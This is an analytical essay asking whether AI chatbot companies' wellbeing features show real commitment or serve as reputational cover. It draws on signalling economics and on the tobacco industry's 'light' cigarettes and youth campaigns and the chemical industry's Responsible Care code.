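# Wellbeing features at AI companies: real commitment or reputational cover?

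## What wellbeing features are, and what would make a promise credible

Wellbeing features are product changes that a company presents as protecting its users' mental health, time or relationships. In AI chatbots, they range from a pop-up suggesting a break to a ban on open-ended chat for everyone under 18. AI companies introduced most of these features voluntarily, before any law in force required them, although the companies often faced lawsuits and draft legislation at the time.

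Cigarette makers, chemical firms, food manufacturers, gambling companies and social networks all took steps against harm before any law required them to, and outsiders argued over whether the steps were worth anything. There is a real case for letting a company try, because it knows its own product and can change it faster than a legislature can pass a bill. The worry is reputational cover, meaning a measure that improves a company's standing or delays regulation without reducing the harm much. People now have similar arguments about chatbots, and they often make little progress because they treat three questions as one: whether the company is sincere, whether it will keep the measure in place, and whether the measure helps anyone.

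### Four kinds of feature

Prompts are the least demanding kind of wellbeing feature. On 4 August 2025 ChatGPT began interrupting long sessions with a pop-up that reads "is this a good time for a break?" above two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI's announcement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), did not specify how long a session had to run before the reminder appeared or how many people the company hoped would stop. 9to5Mac noted in *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) that streaming services and social networks already used the same kind of reminder.

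Controls let someone, usually a parent, decide how the product can be used. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) described a system in which a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The teenager has to agree to the link and can undo it, though the parent is notified. Once the accounts are linked, the parent can set quiet hours when ChatGPT will not run, or switch off voice conversations, memory and image generation. If software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and alerts the parent if it sees acute distress. OpenAI conceded that a determined person can get around its safeguards.

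Changes to model behaviour don't require users to click or opt in, because the company retrains the chatbot to answer differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an October 2025 update to GPT-5, then the model behind ChatGPT, that covered conversations involving psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that answers that fell short of its own standards became 65% to 80% less common.

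Limits on access take away all or part of the product. Character.AI runs companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, with a two-hour daily cap that would shrink until then. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the loss at about 10% of the service's 20 million users. At the time, several families were suing the company, at least one of them over a teenager's suicide, and the US Federal Trade Commission was questioning it and six other companies about their chatbots' effects on children.

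### Why outsiders doubt them

Nobody outside OpenAI could have produced that 65% to 80% figure, and outsiders are poorly placed to check it, because the company holds the conversations, defined good and bad answers, chose what to count and decided what to publish. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work behind it by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising. In a separate comparison on difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than from an older model, GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that figure. But the company controlled the evaluation's design and publication, so this was not an independent test, and it warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with these. The figures also describe only the chatbot's answers, and OpenAI reported nothing on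 whether the people reading them fared any better.

Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer never fully learns its quality, even after using it. *Signaling Social Responsibility* (Johnston, 2005) applied the idea to companies' environmental conduct, which shoppers and investors cannot observe directly. A parent choosing a chatbot is in much the same position. The parent can see that an alert system exists but cannot tell how many emergencies it misses.

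Engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, often increases revenue, so a feature that tells people to stop would seem to lose the company money. OpenAI argued in August 2025 that there is no such conflict. "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," the company wrote, arguing that people who get what they came for will subscribe and stay subscribed, and that less time in the product often means it worked. This is a reasonable argument for a business that relies on subscriptions, since it can profit from customers who rarely use its product, as gyms do.

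Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all staff in October 2025. He wrote that competition was fiercer than ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Strictly speaking, this breaks no promise, because OpenAI had said openly that it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and a person can take every suggested break and still return each morning. But the goal is awkward for OpenAI because, by Turley's account, the safer chatbot was less popular.

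In January 2026, OpenAI announced tests of advertising for American users on its free and $8-a-month plans. Advertising revenue usually rises with use, so the argument from subscriptions now covers less of the business. PPC Land reported that OpenAI executive Fidji Simo promised the company "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and would put users' trust ahead of revenue. That may well be true, but a company would say so either way.

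### What a signal reveals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action can give observers information that words cannot. He imagined an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Any applicant can acquire education, but an amount *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y\** then raises an applicant's wage by 1. More productive workers will get that much education if *y\**/2 is less than 1, and less productive workers won't if *y\** is more than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer's belief that education indicates productivity turns out to be right.

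The same condition carries over to companies. Let *B* be the reputational benefit of some action, *c* its cost to a company committed to its users' wellbeing, and *u* its cost to an uncommitted one. The action separates them when

*c* < *B* < *u*.

If *B* is bigger than both costs, every company acts and observers learn nothing. If it is smaller than both, no company acts. An action that satisfies the condition is a costly signal. Outsiders can learn something about a company from it because an uncommitted company would find it too expensive to copy. The signal depends on the action costing an uncommitted company more than a committed one, not on the size of the cost alone.

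When bad actors can cheaply imitate good ones, the result is what Johnston calls an "uninformative pooling equilibrium". His example of talk that costs nothing is the oil company Shell's announcement that it would not drill in World Heritage sites, when it had no plans to drill in any of them. He also infers that if every firm in an industry issues a responsibility report, the public can conclude that the industry has a reputation for harm, but not which firms cause less of it. Break reminders look similar. Character.AI, a companion service that faces several lawsuits, also gives all its users a reminder after an hour of chat, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Since OpenAI and Character.AI both ship the feature for next to nothing, it can't do much to help the public tell them apart.

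### What a commitment changes

A costly signal reveals what a company is like now, but it need not constrain what the company does later, when it may have new owners or weaker finances. A credible commitment does constrain later behavior, because breaking it either brings a penalty or is impossible. Such a commitment can bind even a company that cares nothing for its users, since a large enough fine will make it behave much like a sincere one, at least where others can observe its conduct.

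The condition is simple to state. A promise holds while keeping it costs less than breaking it. The cost of breaking it depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the punishment, so if *k* is the cost of keeping the promise, *p* the probability of detection and *F* the penalty (a fine, a lost lawsuit, departing customers), the company keeps its word while

*k* < *p* × *F*.

In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs a company $5 million a year in lost use, and the company would face a $40 million penalty if it were caught quietly dropping it. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $4 million, so the company drops the safeguard. If outside testing raises that chance to 50%, the expected penalty is $20 million and the company keeps it, with no change in the law or in anyone's character. Johnston similarly thinks legal liability for false claims is valuable mainly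 because it gives plaintiffs access to a company's internal documents, and less because of the damages a court might award.

Both sides of the inequality can change over time. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites that remark alongside the company's internal projections of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026 and the advertising tests that followed. Altman had stated a view rather than made a promise, so it would be unfair to say he broke one. But the case clearly shows how a company can abandon a position when it becomes expensive and nothing binds the company to it.

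Some writers use "costly signal" for both ideas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and emerging technology, defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender would lose something by backing down from, and lists four ways to send one. A company can tie its hands with a public pledge, sink money at the start, commit to paying costs in instalments, or pay up front for something that may later earn the money back. The list is useful partly because these methods have different effects. Money already sunk may show that a company was serious when it spent it, but the company loses nothing more by changing course. A public pledge binds the company only if some audience will notice and punish a breach. Instalments come closest to both showing that the company is serious and binding it, since it has to keep paying and outsiders can see when it stops.

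### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose an observer knows of 100 chatbot companies and believes that 30 are committed to their users' wellbeing and 70 are not. The observer would give a company picked at random a 30% chance of being committed.

All 100 companies then ship break reminders. The observer's estimate stays at 30%, because both types of company were equally likely to ship them.

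Next, someone offers each company an independent test. A committed company expects to pass, so it gives up little beyond staff time and some embarrassing details. An uncommitted company has to rebuild its product or have a bad result published. These burdens vary by company, so accepting the test doesn't perfectly separate the two groups. Suppose 80% of the committed companies (24) and 20% of the uncommitted ones (14) accept. About 63% of the 38 companies that accept are then committed.

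| What the company does | Committed | Uncommitted | Chance that such a company is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships break reminders | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Accepts an independent test | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Refuses the test | 6 | 56 | 10% |

Refusing a test is also quite informative. Even with a fairly good signal, more than a third of the companies that accept are wrongly judged to be committed, so accepting one test does not prove commitment.

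Outside pressure weakens the signal. If lawsuits and hearings make refusal so damaging that 60% of the uncommitted companies accept too, then 42 of them join the 24, and acceptance raises the estimate only to about 36%. Character.AI's age ban is hard to read as evidence of concern for teenagers for the same reason. Giving up a tenth of its users is a much larger sacrifice than adding a pop-up, but a company with no such concern might have done the same when facing those lawsuits. The same pressure may make the ban more credible as a commitment, because quietly readmitting minors would give the plaintiffs new evidence. How long that deterrent lasts depends on how long the pressure continues.

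### Motive, effect and selection

A measure's effect on users does not depend on why the company adopted it. In Spence's model, education sorts workers without making any of them more productive, and a wellbeing feature could likewise reveal that a company is sincere while doing nothing for its users. A measure that serves the company's interests can also do good. The economist Thomas Lyon, writing in the magazine Regulation (2003), described how the chemical company DuPont volunteered in 1988 to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. DuPont had a substantial lead in the substitutes, so it benefited most when governments tightened the international treaty by 1990 to require a full phase-out. Lyon still judged the environmental benefits substantial.

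Sincerity is little guarantee that a measure will protect users. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the age ban a "good first step", but told Nolan that the company had not addressed what a sudden cut-off might do to young users who had come to depend on its characters. That concern would apply even if everyone at the company meant well. She also objected that the design features behind that dependence remained in place, for adults as well as children.

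It is hard to tell what a measure does, because people and companies choose whether to take part. A selection effect is a difference caused by who joins a scheme or uses a tool, rather than by the scheme or tool itself. Suppose teenagers with linked ChatGPT accounts turned out to have fewer crises than others. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that advised OpenAI, said that parental controls work best alongside continuing conversations about AI and clear family rules. Parents who hold those conversations are probably also more likely to link accounts, so the controls could look effective when the conversations had prevented the crises. The bias could also run the other way, if parents mostly link accounts once they are already frightened. Counting linked accounts would not remove the problem, but offering the tool to some families at random and comparing everyone who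 got the offer with everyone who did not would.

Companies also choose whether to join voluntary schemes. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) recalled his earlier finding with Andrew King that dirtier firms tended to join the American chemical industry's voluntary safety code, perhaps because they needed its protection more. If the same is true of other schemes, anyone who takes membership as a good sign will be misled, and anyone who compares members with non-members will blame the scheme for pollution its members were already causing. King, summarising research on voluntary programmes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, noted that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

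Three questions are worth asking about any voluntary measure, whether for cigarettes or chatbots. What did the company promise, and was the promise precise enough for someone to catch the company breaking it? A vague promise invites symbolic adoption, in which a company announces a policy but largely keeps its existing practice. Did anyone measure harm, or only something easier, such as clicks, sign-ups or the chatbot's own answers? Did regulators leave the measure alone, write it into law, or hold off because the company had acted first, which is the aim of forestalling? The answers also provide the markers, the facts visible from outside that help distinguish a commitment from cover. Motive is not on the list because outsiders can seldom observe it, and knowing it would do little to help a user in trouble.

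## Tobacco: filters, "light" cigarettes and youth prevention campaigns

On 4 January 1954, American cigarette makers ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. Scientists had begun to link smoking with cancer, and reports of their experiments on mice had alarmed the public. *TIRC Announced*, a short account in the industry documents archive at the University of California, San Francisco, counts 14 companies and trade associations behind the advertisement and says it was meant to reach 43 million people.

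The sponsors denied there was proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer. In the text reproduced by the broadcaster PBS, they called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also pledged, though no law required it, to pay for research into smoking and health and to cooperate closely with the people whose job was to protect the public.

### Promises that outsiders could not check

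Outsiders would have had trouble catching anyone breaking these promises. The research pledge produced a research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, and outsiders could see it awarding grants but not what the companies' own chemists were writing. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman wrote in 1962 that much of the company's data on cigarette smoke remained unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing compounds or patentable material. By 1978 company officials valued the council mainly for public relations. In a 1989 survey of scientists with council grants, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

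Some executives may have believed what they signed. An industry lawyer recalled that many officials in 1953 expected the cancer claims to be proved false. George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said in 1954 that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought that its product was harmful. But that promise depended on Philip Morris's own judgment of whether its product did harm, and the industry was still disputing the evidence in the late 1990s.

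The companies thus ran little risk of exposure for some 40 years, until lawsuits forced disclosure. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, two settlements in 1998 and a later federal ruling obliged the companies to publish internal papers they had handed over in court, though they still withhold some as privileged. About 33 million pages were public by 2001. This supports Johnston's argument that lawsuits matter largely because they open a company's files, but the disclosure came very late for smokers who had trusted the 1954 advertisement.

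### Low tar, as measured by a machine

The companies also changed the cigarette, promoting filters in the 1950s and then brands with less tar as technical answers to the cancer scare. They spent billions of dollars designing and marketing these products but did almost no research on whether the people who smoked them were any healthier, so spending alone is weak evidence of commitment.

The tar figures came from a smoking machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute, a method set by the Federal Trade Commission. Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes in the filter, so that each puff drew in air along with the smoke and the machine recorded less tar. David Burns, the senior scientific editor of a government review of these cigarettes, told CancerNetwork that people took in more tar than the machine recorded because drawing hard pulled in far more smoke relative to air,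 and because the holes were exactly where lips or fingers could cover them.

Researchers call this compensatory smoking. Smokers who are used to a certain amount of nicotine make up for a weaker cigarette by puffing harder, inhaling more deeply, smoking more of each cigarette or lighting more of them. Many do so without realising it, and surveys found that few smokers knew about the holes.

A hypothetical example shows how easily the benefit could vanish. Suppose the machine measures 12 milligrams of tar from a cigarette without holes. Holes that make half of each puff air cut the reading to 6 milligrams, and the company advertises the cigarette as light. If a smoker's fingers cover enough holes to reduce the air to a quarter of the puff, the tar rises to 9 milligrams. If the smoker also takes puffs a third larger, the tar returns to 12 milligrams, while the advertised figure is still 6.

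The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine* (2001), edited by Burns, concluded that low-tar cigarettes had not significantly reduced the risk of disease. It used internal documents to show that companies had set out to lower the machine readings and sell the cigarettes to health-conscious customers. It also suggested that low-tar brands might be partly responsible for rising lung cancer among long-term smokers who had switched to them.

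That last suggestion is less certain than the absence of a benefit, because smokers chose their own brands, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Light cigarettes would look safer than they are if health-conscious smokers preferred them, and more dangerous if smokers switched to them because they already felt ill. Even if light cigarettes are no more toxic than ordinary ones, they could do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have quit.

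A government agency, not the companies, set the method for this test. The test still misled the public because it measured smoke in a machine, and manufacturers could design cigarettes to produce low readings. An outside test of chatbots could mislead in a similar way if it scored single replies while users' problems built up over weeks of conversation.

### Campaigns aimed at the young

Cigarette makers also offered to help keep children from smoking. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) cites a 1989 planning document for a major British-based tobacco company as evidence that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective. Companies promoted them anyway, to keep out binding rules and to improve their access to governments. After one such agreement in Britain, researchers found that children were still widely exposed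 to tobacco marketing. The paper attributes the same motives to the industry's youth prevention programmes.

Philip Morris ran "Think. Don't Smoke" on national television from 1998 to 2002. Its advertisements featured teenagers explaining why they had decided not to smoke, but neglected addiction and long-term disease. In February 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, created under the 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and 46 states, launched a rival campaign called "truth". Its advertisements showed rebellious teenagers attacking the industry for marketing to the young and hiding the health effects of smoking.

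*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared the "truth" and Philip Morris campaigns using telephone surveys taken before "truth" began and about ten months into it. A companion report by Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002) gives the details. The first survey included 6,897 people aged 12 to 24 and the second 10,692, of whom 6,233 were aged 12 to 17. About 52% of those approached took part. In the second survey, 75% of those aged 12 to 17 recalled a specific "truth" advertisement and 66% recalled one from Philip Morris, so both campaigns had reached most teenagers.

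Agreement with several of the attitudes promoted by the "truth" campaign shifted by 6.6% to 26.4% in the intended direction between the surveys, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative. Farrelly and colleagues linked exposure to "truth" with stronger anti-tobacco attitudes. They generally found no such link for the Philip Morris advertisements, and teenagers who had seen them were more open to smoking.

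This test was not independent either, since co-author Cheryl Healton was president of the foundation that ran "truth" and another co-author was its chief operating officer. Some questions also favoured "truth" by asking whether cigarette companies lie, which Philip Morris was unlikely to teach. The finding about openness to smoking is more informative because both campaigns claimed to discourage smoking.

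*Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company-Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) used commercial ratings, rather than teenagers' memories, to estimate how many company-funded advertisements the average young person saw in each of 75 American television markets. It matched those estimates to school surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002, adjusting for students' characteristics, local tobacco policy and other anti-smoking advertising.

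Company advertisements aimed at young people had little relation to what students believed or did. Results for advertisements urging parents to talk to their children were worse. Among students in grades 10 and 12 (roughly ages 15 to 18), each additional viewing over four months went with the following changes in the odds:

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sees smoking as harmful | 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
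| Approves of smoking | 1.11 | 1.03 to 1.20 |
| Intends to smoke | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.21 |
| Smoked in the past 30 days | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.19 |

An odds ratio of 1.12 means 12% higher odds. If 20% of a group had smoked in the past month, that increase would bring the share to about 22%. The difference is small for one student but would be worrying across a whole country.

### What the surveys can prove

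Teenagers who are already drawn to cigarettes may pay more attention to advertisements about them. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Mass Media in Discouraging Smoking Behavior* describes an earlier analysis of school surveys in 21 communities, in which students who reported seeing more anti-tobacco advertising were more likely to smoke or be open to smoking. The reviewers suspected that these students were more likely to remember the advertisements. This could also explain the bad result for Philip Morris, although a general interest in smoking advertisements would not easily explain why the result for "truth" was so different in the same surveys.

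In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) surveyed the same students in seven communities over time between 2000 and 2002, which helps to establish what came first. Among students who had not intended to smoke soon, high recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" was associated with 76% higher odds of later intending to, compared with low recall. But recall was not significantly associated with starting to smoke, and among the students least likely to smoke, it was associated with stronger anti-smoking attitudes on three questions. High recall of "truth" was associated with 25% lower odds of becoming a current smoker.

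The study began as an experiment that randomly assigned some communities to receive extra "truth" advertising. The extra advertising made only a modest difference to how many students knew of the campaign, and smoking outcomes did not differ significantly between communities. The researchers therefore compared students by what they remembered, which is much weaker evidence of cause. Fewer than half of the original 34,740 students completed all three surveys, and although the researchers weighted their results to allow for this, smokers were among the most likely to drop out.

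Wakefield's ratings data have a different weakness in that they do not show whether any particular student saw an advertisement. Markets with more company advertising may also have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. The studies are good evidence that the companies' campaigns did little to stop teenagers smoking, and weaker evidence that they led some to start. The National Cancer Institute's later review, *The Role of the Media in Promoting and Reducing Tobacco Use* (2008), reached much the same conclusion. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, quotes its description of industry programmes as "generally ineffective" and reports its warning that they may have led some young people to start smoking. Philip Morris could have produced better evidence by withholding its advertisements from randomly chosen markets.

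Philip Morris's youth prevention programmes may also have had a different goal from public health campaigns, which try to persuade people never to start smoking. HealthDay reported that Carolyn Levy, who directed the programmes, admitted in court that they aimed to delay smoking until age 18. A programme could therefore meet the company's goal even if the teenagers it reached became customers at 18.

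### From the first promise to binding rules

The US Justice Department sued the industry in 1999 under a law against racketeering. In August 2006, in *United States v. Philip Morris*, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for several decades. She barred them from using terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered them to publish corrective statements. According to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, the statements covered the harms of smoking, addiction, second-hand smoke, the manipulation of nicotine delivery and the lack of any significant health benefit from low-tar cigarettes. The companies appealed, and the first statements did not appear on prime-time television and in major newspapers until November 2017.

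In June 2009, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. It gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products and prohibited describing cigarettes as "light", "low" or "mild" without the agency's approval. The prohibition took effect in June 2010. Companies replaced these words with colours, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

| Binding step in the United States | Year | Years after the Frank Statement |
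|---|---|---|
| Law requiring warnings on cigarette packs | 1965 | 11 |
| Ban on broadcast cigarette advertising | 1971 | 17 |
| Federal racketeering ruling | 2006 | 52 |
| Tobacco Control Act | 2009 | 55 |
| Ban on "light" labels takes effect | 2010 | 56 |

Warnings came after 11 years, so smokers did not wait half a century for the first regulation. But the companies kept selling "light" cigarettes for almost a decade after the National Cancer Institute found that they had no significant benefit. The voluntary measures may have contributed to the delay, and the internal documents are good evidence that companies hoped they would. It is harder to say how much they contributed, because the industry also lobbied and fought in court.

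### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

Cigarettes have no safe level of use, so any measure that keeps people smoking does serious harm, and a fall in smoking is almost always good. Chatbots, however, greatly benefit people who use them to study, work or find information. Fewer hours of use might mean that a wellbeing feature has helped someone or that it has interrupted something useful, so a fair test has to measure users' wellbeing as well as their hours of use. A safeguard that works only some of the time can also be well worth having in a product with such benefits.

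Outsiders should also be careful about inferring motive, because the case against the cigarette makers rests on their own files, and it would be unfair to assume that AI companies have similar ones. Compensation is a more useful parallel. Smokers addicted to nicotine made up for "light" cigarettes by inhaling more deeply or smoking more, though chatbot users may not behave the same way. A teenager who reaches a time limit on one service might go to bed or open another chatbot, and the first company's usage figures would look the same either way.

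## Chemicals: the Responsible Care code

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies were already unpopular. The industry's own polls showed that favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. They also showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so an accident at a careless company could hurt careful ones too.

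The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), responded in 1988 by launching a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Members ratified it in October 1989, and companies had to adopt it to stay in the association. The association was open about hoping to forestall regulation, whereas cigarette makers' similar hopes came out in internal papers. Lenox noted that the association gave avoiding costly government intervention as one reason for the code, and argued that self-regulation could cut pollution more cheaply than government rules.

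### What members promised and who checked

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six detailed codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. They covered pollution, plant safety, transport, workers' health, customers' use of chemicals and emergency planning with neighbours. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes required companies to adopt practices without setting targets for the results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount, so a company could comply with a trivial reduction, such as using less paper in its offices.

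Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, there was no deadline at first, and only a consultant hired by the association knew how any individual company was doing. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began naming laggards to a board committee. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure that followed. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code, but to share the ranking only with them. The association says it has never expelled anyone. One board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible for this leniency, because it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

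Outsiders were unlikely to catch a member that ignored the code, and the formal penalty was negligible, so the code was hardly a credible commitment. Supporters hoped that other pressures would make members comply. The association held thousands of meetings a year where executives could embarrass laggards, pass on new values and share methods that cut both pollution and costs.

Robert Roland, a former president of the association, said that it was asking people to "track us" rather than trust it. For *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998), the campaign group U.S. PIRG tested this by phoning 187 member facilities to ask seven basic questions about their chemicals. Only 22% answered all seven, and at 39% the callers never reached anyone who could help. The group was lobbying for stricter disclosure laws at the time, so a bad result suited it, but the facilities could have prevented that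 result by answering the questions.

### Emissions figures that companies had to publish

Researchers could track the companies anyway because of a law passed after Bhopal. From 1987, large manufacturing plants had to report their yearly releases of about 300 toxic chemicals, and the US Environmental Protection Agency published the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. According to LaPlante, the chemical association opposed this law and later sued to keep 152 more chemicals off the list.

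The figures are imperfect because the plants supply them themselves. But non-members have to report too, and the series begins before the code did, so researchers can compare members with non-members before and after the code began. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. A similar study of chatbots would need figures on harm from every company, including those that had promised nothing, and from before the wellbeing features were introduced.

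### How members compared with non-members

King and Lenox used the inventory's figures for 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms took part in the code in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. The inventory includes chemicals as different as chlorine gas and food colouring, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how large an accidental spill must be to require an emergency response, with a pound of arsenic counting as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

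Big plants usually pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant with a given number of workers would typically emit, separately for each narrow branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, so a plant that polluted more than predicted scored above zero. They averaged the scores across each firm's plants, giving more weight to larger ones, and counted a year-to-year fall in the firm's score as improvement.

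Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than their peers or operated in dirtier branches of the industry. Membership was also more common among firms that were large, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised.

The table gives the estimated difference in yearly improvement between members and non-members from 1990 to 1996, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number means members improved more slowly.

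| Unit compared | Members against similar non-members | Each unit against its own record |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.070 (0.040) |
| Plants | −0.021 (0.008) | −0.009 (0.021) |

The estimates in the first column are statistically significant. Firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, so a yearly gap of 0.045 is small, though over six years it would add up to about a third of a standard deviation. The second column removes any permanent difference between members and non-members, so its estimates depend only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, and neither is significant. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the code had slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not accelerated it.

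Based on the reported numbers, I think the comparison of the years before and after the code is more damaging, because it does not depend on firms changing membership.

After 1990, non-members increased their yearly cut in toxicity-weighted emissions by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by only about 2. The gap remained significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record. One explanation they offered is that the code shifted outside pressure onto companies that had not signed it. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were improving, but little faster than before.

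### Joining for the reputation

King and Lenox thought weak performers could use the code as a "smoke screen", because outsiders can't identify the bad companies by a promise that every member signs, just as they can't by a break reminder that every chatbot has. A member sued after an accident could also cite the code as proof that it had followed accepted practice. Joining was also cheap, which was one reason Lenox doubted such schemes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

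This fits the finding that members were dirtier, but that finding also fits a kinder explanation King and Lenox considered, that the dirtiest firms had the most to learn from the others. Most members also did not join to get the code's good name. In the data Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assembled for *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, 89% of participating plants belonged to firms that were in the association before the code took effect. King and Lenox also found no rush of dirty firms to join afterwards. It seems more likely that existing members accepted a promise that required little of them and then did little to keep it, which is closer to symbolic adoption than to a scheme for hiding bad performance.

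### Correcting for who joined

Selection effects could bias these comparisons in either direction, since firms may have joined because they expected trouble cutting pollution or because they were about to reduce it anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, Dow Chemical might join the code partly because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would then become a participant too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed. If membership reduces pollution, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join. This method, called instrumental variables, assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects the Louisiana plant only through membership. It would fail if, for example, Dow developed cleaner equipment for the New Jersey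 plant and installed it in both.

The draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the correction, participating plants had roughly a quarter more toxicity-weighted air pollution per worker than other plants. After it, the difference shrank to about 5% (95% confidence interval: 2% lower to 12% higher), so much of the original gap was a selection effect. The draft also reported increases of 7% to 9% in versions of the analysis that split the period into blocks of years, but these met only a loose standard of significance. For comparison, the average plant's pollution per worker fell by 6% a year.

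The version published in 2013 reported a much larger effect. Participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and its pollution intensity by 15.1%. Pollution across all plants fell by an average of 4% a year, so joining offset nearly four years of average reductions. The published sample had 3,278 plants, about a fifth more than the draft, and the main estimate was now for total pollution rather than pollution per worker. The larger sample probably explains part of the change, since the estimate for intensity rose as well. The size of the harm is uncertain because the estimate tripled between versions, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

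Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not establish why participation might make pollution worse. They suggested that regulators may watch volunteers less closely, or that companies may treat a good deed as permission for a bad one. They also acknowledged that the code might have prompted non-members to clean up, which would make the code look less effective than it was.

### Accidents may have been different

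The code covered accidents like Bhopal as well as pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that participation prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 participating plants, a 69% reduction.

That would be a large reduction for a code without penalties, but the estimate rests on only 304 accidents and was significant only at the 10% level. It also implies that, without the code, participating plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the actual rate at other plants. When the two researchers instead matched participating plants with similar ones outside the code, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which is more believable and still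 worthwhile.

Their explanation is that improving safety saved companies money, since fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Workers also have an obvious interest in avoiding accidents, and much of the improvement comes from closer attention by managers. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the savings may be small when no law limits the chemical. If they are right, a voluntary code works best where companies already have a reason to act and need encouragement. Chatbot companies might likewise do more to prevent suicides, which can lead to lawsuits, than to prevent lost sleep, which rarely does.

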